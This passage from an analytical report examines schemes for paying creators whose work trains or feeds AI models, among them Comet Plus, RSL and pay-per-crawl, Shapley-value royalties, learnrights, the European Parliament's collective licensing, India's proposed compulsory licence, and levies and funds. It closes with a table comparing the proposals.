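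Some search services have offered to pay this way. In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription that passes 80% of its revenue to publishers. Their shares depend on visits from readers, citations in answers and use by AI agents. Perplexity initially set aside $42.5 million. Each subscriber brings in $4 a month for publishers, so Comet Plus would need about 885,000 subscribers for a year to generate that sum. The $42.5 million is therefore a commitment and provides little evidence of what publishers have earned from use.

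ProRata, which runs the search service Gist, promised publishers half its revenue. It uses its own software to estimate how much each source contributed to an answer, dividing credit among a handful of known documents instead of billions.

Pictures can also be licensed for display. Getty Images (2026) announced in June that its pictures would appear in ChatGPT's search results under a multi-year agreement with OpenAI. Because a displayed picture has a known owner, OpenAI could count each appearance, which it can't do for pictures used in training.

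### RSL and payment per crawl

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets websites state their price to AI companies. A publisher adds its terms to robots.txt, the file that sets out which pages automated programs called crawlers may visit. The publisher can ask for a subscription, or for a fee each time a crawler fetches a page or an AI model uses the page in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among RSL's backers when it launched in September 2025. The non-profit RSL Collective negotiates for publishers and is meant to distribute the money, much as a music royalty society does.

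No major AI developer had agreed to honour the standard at launch, and the collective doesn't appear to have published any payouts. A price in robots.txt can't stop a crawler that ignores it. Cloudflare can block such crawlers because its network sits between many websites and their visitors. Its Pay Per Crawl system, introduced in 2025, sends a crawler a "payment required" message and refuses access unless the crawler's owner pays the website's price.

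A fee per crawl is easy to calculate because the website's own server records each visit. But it rewards AI companies for fetching a page once and storing it. If an AI company pays one cent to crawl an article and then uses it in a million answers, the publisher receives one cent. A fee of a hundredth of a cent per answer would bring in $100, but the publisher would have to rely on the AI company to count the answers.

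## Proposed royalties tested against the evidence

Private schemes pay only the contributors that a company has chosen to deal with. Academics, legislators and government committees have proposed much broader systems. Some would measure each contributor's influence on every output, while others would put the money into a common fund without measuring influence.

### A royalty on each output

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) would let developers train on copyrighted works in return for sharing revenue with the owners. When a model produces something that earns money, the owners would split the royalty according to their Shapley values for that output. The score used in the calculation is

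v(S) = log(probability of the output from a model trained on S)

where S is a group of owners. An owner earns most from outputs that the model would have been very unlikely to produce without that owner's works. The proposal is mainly a distribution rule, so a contract or a law would have to set the rate, appoint a collector and decide whether owners can refuse.

Suppose a customer pays for a model's answer to an algebra problem, and two owners have a claim to royalties, A for textbooks and B for novels in the training data. The answer scores −40 without either collection, −20 with only A's, −42 with only B's and −21 with both. A's Shapley value is 20.5 and B's is −1.5, because the novels made the model slightly worse at algebra. A strictly proportional split would give A 108% of the royalty and charge B 8%. A working scheme would have to count negative values as zero.

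The calculation is affordable for a small, specialised model. Eight archives form 256 possible groups, so if one fine-tuning run costs $500, training a model on every group costs $128,000. The developer can then use those models to score every output it sells. With 1,000 catalogues and a frontier model, exact calculation is impossible, and the methods that need less computation have performed poorly on pretraining data.

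Subscriptions cause a second problem. A customer who pays $20 a month and asks 500 questions pays four cents an answer, and a 1% royalty on that is 0.04 cents. Attributing each answer would cost 25 times the royalty even at one cent an answer.

This proposal would pay illustrators when customers ask for illustrations but not when customers ask about tax, which no simpler rule does reliably. But it needs accurate scores for individual outputs, where errors are largest, and owners could raise their shares by splitting their archives between companies. It suits a service with a few known suppliers who have agreed to the method.

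### Licences that contributors can refuse

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose giving copyright holders an exclusive right to license AI training, which they call a "learnright". Holders could refuse, charge a fixed fee or ask for a share of revenue. Contracts would set the base and the rate, and the scheme would need no central collector or common distribution rule.

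A learnright would remove the doubt about whether American copyright law requires permission for training. Pasquale and colleagues also argue that current policy favours machines that process texts over people who engage with them. They expect the market to produce reasonable revenue shares because AI can learn from many sources, so no single owner could demand an excessive price.

That competition also limits what most owners could earn. Only those with large or unusual collections could negotiate a worthwhile share, so a learnright would probably do little for ordinary bloggers.

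Negotiating also costs money. If a developer had to sign contracts with five million owners and each contract cost $50 to arrange, it would spend $250 million before paying any royalties. Peukert (2025) warns in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, that these costs lead developers to sign with a few large rightholders and train on less representative data.

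Critics add that only the largest AI companies can afford so many licences. The US Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) partly answers this by suggesting that a percentage of revenue, with no large upfront payment, may suit smaller developers. A start-up with no sales would then owe nothing yet, but it would still have to find the owners and reach agreements with them unless a collecting society could license many works at once.

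Collective licensing is the European Parliament's preferred solution. Its resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), asks the European Commission to help establish voluntary collective licences in each sector. The European Parliament adopted it by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but it doesn't bind anyone. Its main terms are these:

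- **Base and rate:** Rightholders and AI companies would negotiate both. The Parliament opposes a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment.
- **Collector:** Collecting societies would license works where a sector wants them to, with support from the EU's intellectual property office.
- **Distribution:** The resolution contains no formula for dividing the money.
- **Refusal:** Owners could refuse to license their works for training.
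- **Past use:** The Commission would examine whether developers could immediately pay for works they have already used.

The Parliament's strongest proposals are about enforcement. It wants EU copyright law to apply to every model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and it wants models that break that law kept off the market. If a developer has not been open about its training data, courts would presume that it used the work in dispute unless the developer proved otherwise.

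This would help with a problem that French rightholders already face. Farchy and Blain report that AI companies usually refuse to negotiate with them. Some companies deny using the works, some offer to leave them out of future training, and others reply that they trained outside the EU.

In the preamble to its resolution, the Parliament calls for a list of every protected work a developer has used, which goes far beyond current rules. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the present template for developers' summaries covers the top 10% of the internet domains that a developer scraped, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a developer scraped ten million domains, nine million could be missing from its summary. A photographer's small website would probably be among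 them, and even a listed domain doesn't show which pictures the developer took. The summaries are therefore too coarse for even the simplest distribution rule, equal shares per work.

The Commission says it will "explore the need for new measures" on licensing, but so far it has not committed to a law or a levy. It is reviewing the copyright directive, and the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on how the exception for text and data mining applies. That exception lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right.

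*Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), by the digital-policy group Open Future, argues that the Parliament misunderstands why licences are scarce. Rightholders can already negotiate together, but developers have little reason to sign while training on public material carries little legal risk. The evidence supports this. A 2025 EU Council questionnaire, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, found that such licensing by collecting societies "remains rare in the EU". The Parliament's presumption of use and its ban on non-compliant models would raise developers' legal risk considerably, but neither is law.

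Farchy and Blain propose a voluntary marketplace, which would need no new law. It would offer the files, permission to use them and the price in one digital space. Rightholders would set prices each year for each purpose, but could also sell elsewhere or refuse to sell. Whoever licensed out the catalogue would receive the money and divide it under their existing rules.

The marketplace would solve the practical problem that one party often holds the rights to a work while another has the clean digital copy. Farchy and Blain note that most existing deals involve companies with both, such as news publishers and image banks. In the marketplace, the National Library of France could supply digitised books while the publishers granted the rights. The parties would still have to decide who pays for the infrastructure.

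Unlike a national law, an international contract can bind a developer wherever it trains or sells. But a developer can avoid the marketplace by not signing. Artists had the same problem with the model resale contract of 1971, which few of them managed to use.

Existing deals also suggest that the marketplace would sell little material for pretraining. In January 2025, the French company Mistral licensed articles from the news agency AFP under an agreement that ruled out training on them. Mistral's system looks up the articles while answering questions, and loses access when the contract ends. Farchy and Blain say that most agreements are for keeping answers up to date. Such agreements make payments easier to calculate but leave out most people whose work helped train the model.

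### Licences that contributors cannot refuse

India's government has considered a compulsory licence in more detail than any other. In December 2025, a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper called *One Nation, One License, One Payment*. The law firm blog post BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* sets out the terms:

| Part of the scheme | India's proposal |
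|---|---|
| Royalty base | Global revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted works |
| Rate | A percentage chosen by a government-appointed committee, which courts could review |
| Collector | A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT) |
| Who receives money | Owners who register their works, including those outside any collecting society |
| Right to refuse | None, if the developer had lawful access to the work |
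| Existing models | Developers would owe royalties if their models are still earning money |

Developers would also have to file summaries of their training data. Digital Watch's *India moves toward mandatory AI royalty regime* reports that the committee would probably review the rate about every three years.

The plan has stalled, and India has not enacted the licence. The committee had promised a second paper, on AI outputs, by February 2026, but on 4 October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it still wasn't ready.

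On 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request for an interim injunction against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally found OpenAI's training to be fair dealing, which Indian law permits without payment. The judge added that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources.

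The ruling supports a common objection to all these proposals, which is that developers shouldn't have to pay for something that is already lawful. But the resale right makes collectors pay the artist even though they are entitled to resell their paintings, and legislators could likewise require a royalty for lawful training. The ruling does weaken the bargain that India's committee had in mind, which was to give developers permission in return for payment, because developers who already have permission would get nothing in return.

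The judge's worry about cost applies to a learnright more than to a compulsory licence. Under the licence, a developer in India would deal with one collector and owe a percentage of its revenue, so a start-up without revenue would pay nothing. Having to pay for existing models could still hurt a small company that had already spent its income.

Groups on both sides object to the compromise. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented from the plan and asked for an exception that lets developers train without payment unless owners opt out. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American group representing copyright owners, opposes the compulsory licence. Another critique, *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, points out that in February 2024 India's commerce ministry had considered existing law adequate, with developers needing permission for commercial uses outside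 fair dealing.

India's proposal to base royalties on global revenue creates a larger problem. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year worldwide, including $200 million from Indian customers. A 1% royalty on global revenue would be $100 million, half its Indian revenue. If serving those customers costs $120 million, the company makes $80 million there before the royalty and loses $20 million after it. It would do better to leave India, assuming leaving ends its liability. A 1% royalty on Indian revenue would cost it only $2 million.

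Charging global revenue has some logic, because an Indian novel can help a model answer a question in Canada. But novels from other countries can help too, so those countries could claim a share of the same revenue. If 50 countries each charged 1% of global revenue, the company would owe half of that revenue. Many countries could charge local sales without this problem, because each would be charging different revenue.

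Distributing the money would also be difficult. CRCAT would have one member society for each class of works, so someone would first have to divide the money between books, music, films and pictures. The payment per work would then depend on how many works were registered. If a $100 million pool covers 100 million works, equal shares are $1 per work. If the owners of only ten million works register and share the whole pool, they get $10 per work. Publishers with staff to fill in the forms would therefore gain when bloggers didn't register. The registration rule may also face a legal challenge, since the Berne Convention generally forbids countries from making foreign authors' rights depend on formalities.

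Peukert makes the best economic case for a compulsory licence. In his view, creators should be paid to keep new work coming, and compensating them for old work is not a goal in itself. He cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers have trained on their work. AI needs fresh material to stay useful, so a fall in output would eventually hurt its users too. A compulsory licence gives developers access to everything, while a royalty restores creators' incentive to produce new work. In most versions of his model, this combination is best for society.

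Under his plan, an independent authority would set the rate. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*, he wants the lowest rate that would work, with regular reviews, and is wary of relying on collecting societies because of their costs.

Peukert expects end users to bear most of the royalty through higher prices. He also cites estimates that users gain about ten times as much from AI as the industry earns in revenue. By those estimates, a 1% royalty passed on in full would reduce users' gain by about 0.1%. The loss would be larger if higher prices drove many users away, but a 1% increase on a $20 subscription is only 20 cents.

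His argument is weaker on whether the royalty would encourage anyone to create. Equal shares of about $10 a work won't persuade anyone to write a novel. If only the five million newest works shared a $1 billion pool, each would receive $200. A scheme should therefore pay more for recent works if it is meant to encourage new work, but not if it is meant to compensate people for past use. India's proposal for existing models is better suited to compensation.

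Another advantage Peukert lists is that nobody needs to identify rightholders. This is true only for developers, because the collector would still have to find the rightholders before paying them.

Farchy and Blain have other objections to compulsory payments. Press and music companies told them that uniform treatment tends to lower the price of the most sought-after works. Film producers said that money arriving after a broadcast can't finance a production. Farchy and Blain also think that a blanket licence for online copying, which France debated and rejected about 20 years ago, would have made it harder for legal online services to develop. But they don't rule out compulsion for AI, because it is proving hard to get voluntary licensing started.

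The Parliament received Peukert's analysis in December 2025 but voted against its conclusion three months later, insisting that copyright owners must be free to refuse the use of their work for training. The choice between a compulsory royalty and a right to refuse is partly about values, because even an accurate payment doesn't give an illustrator what they want if they object to helping train a competitor.

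### Levies and common funds

A levy on AI could work like Europe's private copying levies. In many countries, buyers of phones and hard drives pay a small charge that goes to collecting societies, and in return people may copy music or films for their own use. The societies can't see what anyone copied, so they divide the money using surveys and sales figures. Farchy and Blain describe the sums as "far from negligible".

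France Digitale, an association of French start-ups, has proposed something similar for AI. As Farchy and Blain describe it, developers could train on freely accessible web content if they paid compensation, while owners of closed archives would keep the right to refuse. This would preserve the market for valuable private collections, but it could also lead more websites to put their pages behind a login.

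The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has argued for a levy on generative AI services that compete with human authors. The services would pay collecting societies, which would put the money into social and cultural funds for authors. Because the levy would compensate for lost work rather than for copying, nobody would have to prove what was in the training data. A company that trained its model abroad, or distilled it from another model, would owe the levy on the same terms as its rivals.

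The levy is a strong answer to market flight if the law covers foreign sellers. Its base would also be observable, with the usual difficulties over bundles and free services. Distribution is weaker, because collecting societies' rules may send most of the money to publishers and to authors who are already successful. Legislators could reserve a share that authors can't sign away. If a $1 billion levy lost 15% to costs and the law reserved half of the rest for 500,000 professional authors, they would receive $850 each on average, but people outside the societies would receive nothing.

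Open Future wants a levy on the revenue of deployed AI services that would also benefit contributors who never sold their work, such as Wikipedia's editors and open-access archives. Part of the money would go to public AI infrastructure. Its *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) praises India for basing its charge on deployment revenue but criticises it for paying only rightholders. This criticism applies to most of the proposals. Volunteers who wrote an encyclopedia under a free licence may have contributed more to a language model than many commercial publishers, but a scheme that follows copyright licensing would leave them out.

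France already finances films in a comparable way, through earmarked taxes that go to its national cinema centre's support account. Farchy and Blain suggest exploring a similar tax on AI companies' turnover. A $1 billion fund could pay for 40,000 grants of $25,000, each enough for many writers or illustrators to finish a project. Such grants would do more to produce new work than paying $10 for each existing work.

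But somebody has to choose the winners, and a photographer whose 10,000 pictures helped train a model might apply every year and get nothing. National funds would probably favour residents, even though the models were trained on works from all over the world. A later government could also divert the money, as it could with any tax.

A general dividend would avoid favoring some contributors over others by paying everyone the same, on the grounds that nearly everybody who has written online has contributed something and nobody can measure how much. Sharing $1 billion a year among the roughly 340 million residents of the United States would give each about $3, even if nobody in any other country got a share of revenue earned worldwide. Paying it through the tax system could keep costs low, but a dividend this small would be mainly symbolic. It would become worth having only if the charge took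 a much larger share of AI revenue, and it would then be a tax policy rather than a royalty for contributors.

### The proposals against five questions

For voluntary licences, the answers in the table depend on what each contract says. For compulsory charges, they assume a low rate.

| Proposal | Can anyone observe the base? | Who bears the charge? | Can companies avoid it? | What does paying out cost? | How accurate must attribution be? |
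|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley royalty per output | Yes for single sales, poorly for subscriptions | Developers and customers | Yes, unless a law covers all sellers | Very high for large models | Very accurate for every output |
| Learnright | Yes, if the contract gives a right to audit | Developers, customers and owners who accept lower upfront fees | Yes, by training abroad, unless the law covers sales | High, with a separate contract for each owner | No attribution for fixed fees or agreed shares |
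| European Parliament's collective licences | Yes, through negotiated reporting | Developers, customers and owners who accept lower upfront fees | Hardly, if the EU bars models that don't comply | Moderate for members of societies | A list of works, unless a sector chooses more |
| French voluntary marketplace | Yes, through annual licences | Developers, customers and owners who accept lower upfront fees | Yes, by not signing | Low for large catalogues, higher for individuals | None between catalogues with separate prices |
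| India's compulsory licence | Mostly, but it requires worldwide accounts | Probably customers, mostly | Yes, by leaving India if the royalty exceeds the profit there | High, with possibly millions of registered owners | None for the total, but a rule for dividing it |
| Peukert's statutory licence | Mostly, if it charges sales to local users | Mostly customers | Partly, by running open models privately | High for small owners, unless automated | None for the total, but a rule for dividing it |
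| Levy paid to collecting societies | Mostly, except for bundles and free services | Probably customers, mostly | Partly, by running open models privately | Low for existing members | None |
| Creators' fund | Mostly, except for bundles and free services | Probably customers, mostly | Partly, by running open models privately | Low per euro for large grants | None |
| General dividend | Mostly, except for bundles and free services | Probably customers, mostly | Partly, by running open models privately | Low only through an existing payment system | None |
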